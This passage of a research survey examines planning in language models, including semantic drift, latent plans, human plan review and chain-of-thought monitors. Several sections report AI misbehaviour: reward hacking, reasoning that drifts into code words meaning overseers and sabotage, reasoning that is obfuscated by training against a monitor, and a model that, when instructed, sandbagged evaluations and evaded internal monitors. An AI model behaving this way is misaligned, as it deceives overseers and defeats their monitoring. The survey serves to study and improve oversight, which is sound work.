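$$\theta_{I1}:\ \theta_E - \tfrac12, \qquad \theta_{I2}:\ -\left(\theta_E - \tfrac12\right), \qquad \theta_E:\ \theta_{I1} - \theta_{I2}.$$

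Suppose both instructors start at 0.3 and the executor at 0.6, as before. The executor doesn't move at first because $\theta_{I1} - \theta_{I2}$ is zero. The instructors' habit of saying "push blue" for a triangle is wrong in one task and right in the other, so the two tasks push the executor equally in opposite directions. Meanwhile, because the executor slightly prefers the ordinary meaning, the first instructor learns to say "push red" for a triangle and the second learns to say "push blue". This makes $\theta_{I1} - \theta_{I2}$ positive, which pushes the executor up to 1. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens for any executor that starts above one half, provided the instructors start the same.

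Without that condition, the executor could still learn to read the words backwards. This would happen if the instructors started at 0.1 and 0.9, so that each named the wrong colour 90% of the time in its own task, and the executor started at 0.6. Sharing an executor protects against errors that differ between tasks but not against an error common to all of them. In the shop, training the writer on complaints, delivery questions and product advice together wouldn't help if customers in all three cases preferred promises that the plan didn't authorise.

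### Drift in a strategy game

Jacob and colleagues also tested the idea in MiniRTS, a computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and attack each other's bases. Earlier researchers had recorded 5,392 games in which one person wrote instructions and another carried them out. Jacob and colleagues trained an instructor and an executor to imitate these people, then trained both further with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. The instructor could only choose among the 500 most common human instructions, so every message was normal English, even if its effect had changed.

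Other versions of the game changed which units beat which. The researchers trained some executors on one set of rules and others on three sets at once, with a separate instructor for each set. Under the original rules, models trained only by imitation won 30.3% of games against a pool of simple programs. Further training on those rules raised this to 65.7%, and training with an executor shared across three sets of rules raised it to 76.5%.

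They measured drift by pairing each executor with an instructor it hadn't trained with. An executor that had developed a private code with its training partner should do worse with the new instructor than one that still understood instructions in the ordinary way.

| Instructor | One set of rules: games won (%) | Same, with three times the training (%) | Three sets of rules: games won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
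| Imitates people, original rules | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
| Trained on rules D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained on rules E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Trained on rules F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

Most of the shared executor's 12 to 15 point lead over the ordinary one came from extra practice. Each executor played the same number of games per set of rules, so the shared one had three times as much practice in total. In the fairer comparison, between the last two columns, the shared executor leads by only 1.5 to 4.2 points.

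In a more direct test, the researchers counted how often the executor built the wrong unit when told to build a particular one, such as an archer. The error rates for each type of unit summed to 2.98 for the executor trained on one set of rules and 1.98 for the shared executor. If the sum covers all six units in the game, the executors built the wrong unit on average about half and a third of the time, respectively. Some of these errors probably existed before the final training, because an executor trained only to imitate people also makes mistakes.

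The word "swordman" changed meaning more than the names of other units did. Spearmen are slightly stronger overall in this game, so an executor that read "swordman" as "spearman" won more often. The same pressure would teach the shop's writer to treat "ask for a photograph" as "refund".

The shared executor still depended on its instructions. Under rules D it won 88.3% of games with an instructor trained on those rules, but only 33.2% with random instructions. It also misread some instructions, which a test that only edits the plan would not detect. A better test for the shop would be to give the trained writer plans written by a person and check whether the replies do what that person meant.

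### Other ways to hold words in place

Jacob and colleagues list several other remedies that researchers have tried: tying words to images in translation systems, periodically retraining models on each other's output, and making agents talk to many partners. They also point out that human word meanings are fairly stable, especially for common words and in large populations, so a larger and more varied group of speakers might help models too.

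Another approach is to keep the system close to human behaviour. Bakhtin and colleagues did this with Cicero's planning model, and Viteri and colleagues penalised reasoning that departed too far from the original model's way of writing. Like freezing the executor, both methods restrict what the system can learn.

When a solver executes the plan, the plan's meaning can't change. But as with the programs of Lyu and colleagues, the plan can still misstate the problem, for example by making the goal easier than the task requires. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) trains a model to translate planning problems into a formal language that a solver can read, using a method that divides the work into writing, judging and editing. The solver found a solution in 70.8% of cases, and in 66.3% of cases the specification was also faithful to the task. About 6.4% of the solved cases therefore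 had a specification that didn't match the task.

### Drift in current models' reasoning

The answer-only training that Kambhampati and colleagues criticise resembles the signalling game, because the reward doesn't depend on the words that came before the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study what this does to the reasoning. They define drift as the distance between human writing and the model's writing:

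$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(z, y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z, y \mid x)\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. The distance is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows without limit as the model makes human-like text less and less likely. Unlike semantic drift, this measure covers any departure from human writing, including changes in style.

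Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only the answer puts no limit on drift, since the model can write anything as its reasoning as long as the answer is right. Training the model to imitate worked solutions does set a limit, because it would score badly if it made the reasoning in its examples very unlikely. These results don't establish how much drift training usually produces, and they note that other work suggests reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model.

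They also prove that any cap on drift caps the reward a model can reach, and suggest that developers may be unable to keep reasoning readable without hurting performance. The proof doesn't establish that much, because the measure includes the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model reasons in exactly the same words but answers correctly 99.9% of the time. Its drift is

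$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.999} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.001} \approx 0.37,$$

and it would be infinite if the model were never wrong. Sullivan and Koller reply that if the same reasoning now leads to different answers, its meaning must have changed. That is plausible for problems on which people's reasoning is itself wrong, but much less so for a model that has only stopped making slips at the end. They haven't yet tested this result in experiments.

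Their experiments do address when drift occurs. They trained three small models on school mathematics, either by rewarding correct answers or by imitating worked solutions, with five runs of each. To measure legibility, they showed other models part of the reasoning without the question and asked them to guess which answer it would reach. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) similarly ask whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning.

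| Model | Correct before training (%) | After rewarding answers (%) | After imitation (%) | Legibility gap at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 23 | 32 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3 | 12 | 24 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 79 | 63 | +0.01 |

The last column compares how legible the two kinds of model are. A negative number means the reasoning was harder to follow after training on rewards. Llama and Gemma, which had to learn the task almost from scratch, became less legible. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, and its reasoning stayed as legible as before. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model learns to do something new. However, only one of the three models already knew the task, and other differences between it and the other two may explain the result.

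Low legibility can also come simply from bad reasoning in ordinary words. In one of their examples, a Llama model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. They count this as a change in what the model's words refer to, but it could equally be a reasoning mistake. Comparing models of similar accuracy reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Llama runs trained on rewards had more trouble following each other's reasoning than the imitation runs did, and the same was true of Gemma. Each run seems to have drifted in its own direction, even though the runs in each family started from the same model and trained on the same problems. This matters for anyone who hopes to use one model to monitor another.

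Evidence about larger models consists mostly of examples. A comment on the forum post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* cites OpenAI's o3, which wrote phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. The commenter doubts that o3 learned this as an efficient shorthand, since o3 repeats the same word several times, and suspects that its writing drifted because nothing in training prevented it. Sullivan and Koller also reproduce a nearly unreadable GPT-5 passage that METR found during an evaluation.

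*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* gives examples that are easier to misread, in which "watchers" apparently means human overseers and "fudge" means sabotage. These are more worrying for an inspector than nonsense such as "disclaim disclaim", which anyone can see is strange. A sentence about fudging a result has an ordinary reading, and a reader who accepts it will mistake sabotage for rounding. These examples show that drift happens in advanced models but not how often.

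*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* comes closer to an experiment. It trained smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics under several settings. Some of these, especially a high sampling temperature, produced accurate models whose reasoning contained nonsensical tokens. Training settings unrelated to secrecy can therefore make reasoning harder to read.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes how training against a monitor can make reasoning look clean without changing the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch. This could happen if developers reward reasoning that looks normal.

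### Plans that were never in words

Some planners output codes or lists of numbers instead of words. These latent plans start with no ordinary meaning, so the question is whether people can assign them one.

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush proposed an early kind of learned plan in 2018, called a neural template. Their model divides a sentence into segments and assigns each segment a numbered state. A template is a sequence of these states. The states have no labels, but a reader can list the phrases that a state usually produces and guess its role, such as introducing a restaurant's price.

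Meta's Large Concept Model, from 2024, represents each sentence as a vector. It predicts the vector for the next sentence, which serves as the plan, and a separate decoder turns that vector into words. The decoder makes the plan readable without labels, but its output is the sentence itself, so reading the plan this way tells a person very little that the finished text doesn't.

Each of Cornille and colleagues' codes covers many sentences. A program converts every sentence in a set of Wikipedia articles into a vector and groups similar vectors into clusters, which nobody names. A planner learns to predict which cluster the next sentence will belong to, and the language model writes the sentence conditioned on that prediction.

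At first the planner passed a single cluster to the language model and stayed frozen while that model trained. Cornille and colleagues then had it pass a weighted mixture of all the clusters, which let them train both parts together. Perplexity fell slightly, from 25.55 to 25.23 with a small GPT-2 model and from 11.46 to 11.37 with the larger OLMo, but the quality of generated text didn't improve consistently. The change also makes the plan harder to interpret, because a reader now gets a long list of weights instead of a single cluster whose meaning they might have learned.

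Training the two parts together also creates a risk much like semantic drift. Once the planner learns from the language model's errors in predicting words, its output no longer has to describe the next sentence's cluster. Cornille and colleagues found that it helped to keep training the planner on its original task as well, which held the codes near their original meaning. Perplexity with GPT-2 was then 25.24, almost the same as the best result, and the order of sentence types in the generated text looked more like that of real articles.

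### A latent plan that worked better than words

The strongest case for latent plans comes from robot control. In *Reasoning as a Distribution*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that must pick up one of two identical cubes when its instruction doesn't specify which. Their planner samples a plan from a learned distribution, and a program that controls the robot's movements receives the plan and the camera image. For this task, the researchers defined the plan as three coordinates that identify the target cube.

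To steer the robot, they trained a small classifier to recognise which plans lead to which cube, and used it to push the sampling towards the requested cube. They compared this with several ways of giving the same controller the command in words. The steering range below is the difference in the robot's choices between opposite commands, where 0 means the command had no effect. The figures are averages over three training runs.

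| How the robot received the command | Steering range | Successful grasps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent plan | +0.54 | 33 |
| Cube chosen by a model that reasons in words | +0.02 | 50 |
| Instruction added to the controller's prompt | +0.18 | 13 |
| Sentence converted to the same form as the plan | −0.03 | 6 |

The second row is the most informative comparison. The robot grasped cubes more often with commands from the model that reasons in words than with the latent plan, so poor grasping can't explain why it ignored the request. The steering figures in the last two rows are hard to interpret because the robot rarely grasped anything. Given a latent plan and a contradictory command in words, the robot followed the plan in all 240 trials.

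*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) found nearly the opposite in another system, so this doesn't show that robots generally follow numbers better than words. Changing the instruction altered the robot's actions 1.58 times as much as resampling its random noise did, while erasing the planned endpoint altered them only 0.6% as much as resampling did. Erasing every endpoint in the plan didn't change the success rate. In a redesigned version where the plan had a strong effect, the success rate fell to 15% because the robot followed the planned movement and relied too little on its camera.

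Cercola and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. A controller, like a writer, has no use for a plan it can guess from what it already sees. They tested this by changing only the training demonstrations. In the original demonstrations, the scene partly gave away the right choice, and the steering range was +0.19. It rose to +0.65 when they used pairs of demonstrations with opposite choices in the same scene. For text planning, this suggests training the writer on examples in which the same context leads to different plans.

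The researchers also tested whether people need to design the plan's coordinates. They trained a network to compress the robot's future path into two numbers, without giving it any information about objects or goals, and introduced labels only after freezing the network. Steering with this learned code raised the share of requests the robot followed from 50% to 78%, and worked about as well as steering with the hand-designed coordinates. The highest rate possible with the code was about 92%.

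Such a code lets a person control the robot without knowing what the two numbers mean. Someone can ask for the left cube and usually get it. But the classifier can label only distinctions that someone defined, such as left and right, and the numbers may carry other information through leakage. If the robot also chose a riskier path for one kind of object, the labels wouldn't reveal it. All of these tests were in simulation, and adding the plan made the robot worse at grasping in one of the other simulated environments.

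### What readability costs

If latent plans worked much better than written ones, developers would have a strong reason to use them even if no one could read them. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, compared the two. One agent produces a plan, and a second agent carries it out after receiving either the words of the plan or the vectors from which the first agent generated them.

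| Version (7-billion-parameter Qwen model) | Familiar household tasks (%) | New household tasks (%) | Mathematics problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan passed as vectors | 70.5 | 65.4 | 36.9 |
| Same plan passed as words | 64.3 | 62.4 | 34.4 |
| No plan | 62.1 | 62.2 | 33.3 |
| Separate model trained on full written plans | 67.1 | 64.9 | 38.4 |

The vectors scored 2.5 to 6 points higher than the same plan in words. The agent's success on familiar household tasks fell to 61.4% when it received vectors from a different task, so it was using their content. But Du and colleagues designed the system around vectors, so the model in the last row, which trained on written plans, is a better measure of how well written plans can work. Compared with that model, the vectors scored 3.4 points higher on familiar tasks, half a point higher on new ones, and 1.5 points lower on mathematics. On the hardest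 mathematics problems they scored slightly higher, 15.8% against 15.1%.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is also mixed. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's finding that penalising a model for mixing languages made its reasoning more readable but its answers worse. They doubt that mixing languages is true drift, since bilingual people do it too. In their own experiments, though, the Llama and Gemma models that became less legible were also less accurate than those that imitated worked solutions. In MiniRTS, the shared executor kept more of the ordinary meaning of its instructions than executors that specialised in one set of rules, and it usually won more often. Under one set of rules, however, it won 83.5% of games after extended training, compared with 91.4% for the specialised executor.

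In studies that measured both, readable plans have usually lowered accuracy by a few points or not at all. Most of these models are small, and the gap could widen for larger ones. Speed may be a stronger reason to replace written plans with vectors. Du and colleagues compressed a plan into as few as eight vectors, which made communication up to 24 times faster while the agents performed almost as well. Unlike the uncompressed vectors, which came with a written plan that a person could check, the compressed ones come with no text.

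## Whether plans help people predict and audit a model

When writing a plan makes a model somewhat slower or less accurate, the plan is worth keeping only if it helps someone, for example by letting a person predict what the model will write or an auditor find out what went wrong.

Information theory limits how much a plan can help with prediction. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

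$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Let $Z$ be the plan and $X$ the text, with the context fixed. The uncertainty about the pair is $H(Z) + H(X \mid Z)$ if we consider the plan first, and $H(X) + H(Z \mid X)$ if we consider the text first. These are equal, so

$$H(X) = H(Z) + H(X \mid Z) - H(Z \mid X).$$

Suppose the shop's model sends one of four equally likely replies to a complaint. A refund and a replacement serve the intent "settle it now", and requests for a photograph and for the order number serve "find out more". The table gives the uncertainty in bits for a writer that follows the intent and for one that ignores it.

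| Writer | About the intent | About the reply, given the intent | About the intent, given the reply | About the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the intent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ignores the intent | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With the first writer, someone who knows the intent has 1 bit of uncertainty left about the reply instead of 2. The total is still 2 bits, the same as for an ordinary model that sends these four replies equally often, because the choice of intent accounts for the other bit. The plan therefore helps an observer who sees it before the reply, but someone who wants to know in advance how the model will treat future customers still has to predict which intent the planner will choose.

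Rearranging the formula shows that a plan can't remove more uncertainty about the text than there was about the plan. A choice between two intents can remove at most 1 bit. A plan that fixed every word would remove all the uncertainty, but reading it would be the same as reading the text.

In the kettle example from the first section, the planner chose "refund now" 10% of the time and the writer followed its plan 95% of the time. An observer's uncertainty about whether a reply contains a forbidden promise is 0.58 bits without the plan and 0.29 bits with it. Always guessing "no promise" is correct for 86% of replies, while reading the plan and assuming the writer will follow it is correct for 95%.

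These figures assume an ideal observer who knows all the probabilities. Cicero's drop in perplexity measured how much an intent helps a language model, not a person. Experiments are needed to find out whether people benefit too.

### Which parts of a plan to state

Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, asked which parts of a plan tell a listener most. They scored each statement $o$ about a robot's plan $\pi^*$ by how much it should raise the listener's belief in that plan:

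$$\text{gain}(o) = \log_2 P(o \mid \pi^*) - \log_2 \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[P(o \mid \pi)\big],$$

where the average covers all the plans that the listener thinks possible. If there are three equally likely plans of the same length, naming an action that all three contain gains nothing. Naming an action that only the true plan contains gains $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, which identifies the plan.

In one experiment, 10 people tried to infer a robot's goal from its plan in 12 simulated scenes. In each scene, a person meets the robot in a warehouse corridor and asks what it is doing. The robot is going to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. The participants read its plan one action at a time and, after each action, picked the goal from three options or said they didn't know. The actions appeared in plan order, in reverse order, or with the most informative first.

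When participants read the most informative actions first, they named the right goal 85% of the time after 20% of the plan, or about two actions. They needed half the plan to do as well in reverse order, and nearly all of it in the plan's original order. The original order worked badly because it began with statements like "I will navigate to the central corridor", which fit almost any goal. The informative order began with the objects the robot would collect.

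The study was small, but it directly measured whether people could predict a goal from part of a plan. The result probably applies to writing too. "Apologise" appears in nearly every plan for answering a complaint, so an inspector with little time should look first at what the plan says about the refund. However, the robot's statements were always true and its plan never changed, so the participants had no reason to doubt either.

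An agent can also show its intent through its actions. In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) describe a simulated agent that avoids actions that would suggest a different goal. At the strongest setting, its legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but its chance of getting through a tunnel without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%.

### Forecasting actions from stated thoughts

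An early experiment measured how well an agent's stated thoughts predicted its actions. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) used a million demonstrations to train an agent to imitate both the actions and the thoughts of a demonstrator. The agent moved around a simulated grid of rooms on missions such as opening a door or putting one object next to another. At each step it wrote a thought, then chose an action based on the thought, the mission and what it had seen. The demonstrator was a program, and fixed rules turned its internal state into sentences such as "open red door to explore".

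Hu and Clune measured how often the agent announced an action before taking it, leaving out movement. It did so almost every time, even on missions much longer or more complicated than those in training.

This score doesn't measure how often announcements were wrong. Suppose the agent announces 200 times that it will pick up a ball, but does so only 100 times. The agent announced every pick-up, so the score is 100%, but an observer who believed the announcements would have been wrong half the time.

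They also tested whether someone reading the agent's thoughts could stop it before it did something unsafe. After training, they declared a behaviour unsafe and halted the agent whenever its thoughts showed it planning that behaviour. They ran the test separately for touching red items, picking up balls, and picking up the object named in the mission. Halting the agent eliminated nearly all of the unsafe behaviour in each test, without further training.

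The results show that thoughts can predict actions well enough that the actions can be prevented, at least when both are simple. They don't show how much the thoughts added, because Hu and Clune didn't compare their method with a monitor that saw only the mission and the agent's surroundings. When the mission asks for a purple box, anyone who reads it can guess that the agent will pick one up. Thoughts that come from fixed rules are also far easier to check than the free text of a current language model.

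### People who review an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the largest study of plan review covered here. Its 248 participants used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model. The assistant wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the actions, some could do both, and some neither. Each person worked on six tasks, three with a correct plan and three with a flawed one.

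The researchers asked each participant whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. They counted the answer as right if the person trusted a plan that deserved full marks or distrusted one that didn't. The table combines the two groups that could edit plans and the two that couldn't, weighted by size. The last column covers people who could change neither the plan nor the actions.

| Task | Starting plan | Trust was right, no editing (%) | Trust was right, editing allowed (%) | Correct results with no user involvement (%) |
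|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 16 | 20 | 0 |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 16 | 19 | 78 |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 6 | 9 | 44 |
| Set alarms | Correct | 96 | 85 | 95 |
| Book flights | Correct | 85 | 86 | 98 |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 81 | 80 | 6 |

People who couldn't edit the plans trusted correct and flawed ones equally often, 87% of the time, so on average reading the plans didn't help them tell good from bad. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". He et al. think the plans' clear structure made them look reliable.

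In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant carried out only one action per step, so the second transaction never happened. The tutorial had explained this rule, but a participant who understood the plan's wording could still predict the wrong result by forgetting it.

The other tasks show that judging a plan and predicting its outcome are different skills. The credit card plan was flawed, so the researchers counted trust in it as a mistake, but the assistant completed the task 78% of the time without help. The trip plan was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across the study, about a third of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan ended in the wrong result.

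Letting people edit plans didn't improve their judgement. With the currency plan, editing raised the share of correct results from 0% to 10–13%, but average plan quality fell slightly because people also made good plans worse. In the alarm task, correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. People who edited plans were also less confident in them and reported a heavier mental load.

The study has no group that worked without seeing a plan, so it can't show whether plans helped or harmed people's predictions overall. A better model would make fewer errors, but people used to trusting its plans might find each one harder to spot.

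People say that plans help them. In *SHRIMP* (2026), users rated a robot system as more transparent when they could see and edit its plan than when it showed none ($p = 0.026$), and 19 participants said that seeing the steps helped them understand it. Some used the steps to find out how the robot had interpreted their request. In interviews with six users for *Plover* (2026), a tool for steering agents that operate computer programs, people wanted to inspect the agent's plan before it acted. But one participant mistook a proposed replacement plan for additions to the current plan. Like the ratings of intents in *Speaking with Intent*, these opinions show that people find plans readable and useful, but not that plans help them predict a model's behavior better.

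*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of a spreadsheet agent with and without a planning mode, uses a measure that could help test whether plans let people predict and audit a model. It records whether a user states each requirement unprompted, after a question from the agent, after reading its plan, or only after seeing its edits. When a user adds a requirement after reading the plan, it is a sign that the plan revealed a misunderstanding before it caused damage.

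### Monitors that read the reasoning

People can't review everything that a widely used model does. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that human monitoring of agents is unlikely to keep up as their work becomes more complex. It proposes using a model's written reasoning to catch reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious. It also explains that if training penalises a model for showing bad intentions in its answers but doesn't judge its reasoning directly, the reasoning may still reveal them.

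A monitor that reads the reasoning must do better than one that sees only the actions to justify the effort. Let $B$ be whether the model misbehaved, $C$ the context, $A$ the actions and $Z$ the reasoning. The most that reading the reasoning can add is

$$H(B \mid C, A) - H(B \mid C, A, Z) = I(B; Z \mid C, A).$$

Monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its actions has no benefit if the actions already reveal the misbehaviour, or if the reasoning contains nothing relevant for even a perfect monitor to use. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers disclose when this benefit shrinks, whether because the reasoning has become less useful or because methods for monitoring actions have improved. In both cases, they should reconsider how much effort to spend on keeping the reasoning readable.

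To measure a monitor's accuracy, researchers need to know which runs contained misbehaviour. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes a coding task with three tests, of which the model sees two. Code that passes only those two counts as a hack. The researchers can therefore use the third test to identify hacks, and compare the results with the judgements of a monitor that reads the question and the reasoning but not the code.

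Another approach is to insert a cue that changes the model's answers, as in the hint experiments. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores a monitor by

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{share of successes with the cue that the monitor flags}}{\text{share of those successes that the cue caused}},\; 1\right).$$

Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of runs without the cue and 80% with it. If the cue never causes a failure, it causes half of the successes in runs with the cue. A monitor that attributes 30% of those successes to the cue scores 0.6. The paper applies this score to models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times, and uses monitors with access to different parts of each run. The score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would get the maximum score.

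*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) uses a measure called g-mean², which normally multiplies the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches by the share of good behaviour it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 on this measure. The paper studies models that learned to hack because their training rewarded the wrong thing. They hacked on at least 59% of coding tasks and at least 93% of the two other kinds of task, while the control models hacked on 5% on average.

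Replacing a weak monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, with a much newer one, GPT-5.6-luna, raised two versions of the score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. On coding tasks, the monitors did well when the reasoning contained a draft of the solution, which a stronger monitor could check against the question. On tasks where a judge model graded the answers, the stronger monitor didn't help. This fits the formula above, since a stronger monitor can't recover information that the reasoning doesn't contain.

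### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Reasoning can also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, which is less likely to contain incriminating information. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

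The most worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection. The model could then deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

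These tests show what the model can do when told to, not what it usually does. OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

How to interpret that comparison depends on how OpenAI produced the flags. If the system that raised them relied on the models' reasoning, lower monitorability could explain some of the fall. Hypothetically, a monitor that catches 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's would raise half as many flags for Astra even if both models misbehaved equally often. The other evaluations in the overview make real improvement plausible, but a count of flags from such a system can't establish it.

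OpenAI says that preserving readable reasoning remains a core research goal, and that the results show a need for ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning. Candidates include analyzing activations and checking plans that the system must act on, like the shop's refund field.

### What an auditor can do with a log of plans

In the kettle example, an inspector could use the log of plans to trace a bad reply to the planner or the writer. An auditor can also use it to tell which of the two has changed over time. Suppose the share of the shop's replies that make forbidden promises rises from 14% to 23% after an update. The planner may now choose "refund now" 20% of the time instead of 10%, since $0.20 \times 0.95 + 0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.23$. Or the planner may be the same while the writer follows its plans only about 84% of the time instead of 95%. Both changes produce the same share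 of bad replies, but the auditor can tell them apart by counting how often "refund now" appears in the log.

An auditor can also sort records by intent when the texts are identical, as with the messages Cicero sent Russia under a hostile plan and a milder one. If the system records a plan before it acts, a checker can stop the action, as Hu and Clune's did.

Stated plans can also help developers find faults in training. Hu and Clune noticed that their agent often failed in tests because it kept switching between wrong thoughts without trying anything new. The part that chose actions had trained only with the demonstrator's correct thoughts, so the agent had never practised recovering from a mistake. They then gradually replaced the correct thoughts with the agent's own during training, and performance improved greatly. The agent's movements alone would have shown that it was stuck, but not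 that it was repeating the same bad plans.

All of this relies on the log being accurate, but in the hint experiments models often left out the influence that decided their answer. An auditor who doesn't trust the log can try to infer intentions from behaviour instead. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this without access to the agent's internal workings or goals.

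The auditor watches the agent and sorts the situations it meets into simple categories. Counting how often each action leads from one category to another gives a graph of the agent's behaviour. The auditor then proposes goals that the agent might have, such as delivering soup, and uses the graph to calculate how strongly the agent seems to intend each goal at any moment. The auditor can also use the graph to answer questions about what the agent wants, how it is likely to pursue it, and why it would take a particular action. If large parts of the agent's behaviour fit none of the goals, the auditor proposes others.

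This method doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, but the auditor has to think of the right goal and choose useful categories. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also point out that reliable explanations tend to be harder to understand, and simple ones can mislead. With a log of the agent's plans, the auditor can test the goals recorded there without having to guess them, and can investigate the cases where the agent's behaviour doesn't fit.

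### The comparison that nobody has made

None of these studies takes one model, runs it with and without plans, and measures how well outside observers predict what it will do. Hu and Clune compared their agent with a nearly identical one trained without imitating thoughts, but they measured how many missions each completed, not how predictable they were. In the study by He and colleagues, every participant saw a plan, so there was no comparison group without one. No one has reported running the observer test that MIRI proposed.

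Simply comparing a model with plans to one without would also be misleading, because plans change what a model does. *The Default Trap* (2026) tested three agents in 60 decision situations, with six kinds of guidance and three repeats, for 3,240 runs. The guidance ranged from a full plan to one sentence to nothing. One version kept the plan's general advice but replaced the sentence that favoured a particular option with a neutral reminder. For one agent handling airline requests, adding this neutral plan still raised the share of runs in which the agent chose one of the options by 26.7 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 46.7).

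A fair experiment therefore needs at least three groups of observers. The invented figures below show how often each group correctly predicts whether a reply will contain a forbidden promise.

| Model | What the observers see | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without plans | Context | 86 |
| With plans | Context | 94 |
| With plans | Context and plan | 97 |

In this example, reading the plan adds only 3 points. Another 8 come from the planning step making the model behave more regularly, and observers get those without reading any plans. Comparing only the first and last rows would attribute all 11 points to the plan.

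The observers should make a specific prediction before they see the reply. Asking them whether they trust the plan would repeat the problem in He and colleagues' study, where people trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones. Some plans should be wrong, and in some runs the writer should depart from its plan. Otherwise, an observer who believes every plan would score as well as one who reads carefully.

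Language models could also act as observers, which would make large experiments cheap. But a model might pick up patterns in a plan's wording that people miss, so a good score from a model wouldn't show that people can use the plan. Human observers should have time to learn how the writer treats its plans, because participants in He and colleagues' study had to know that the assistant carried out only one action per step.
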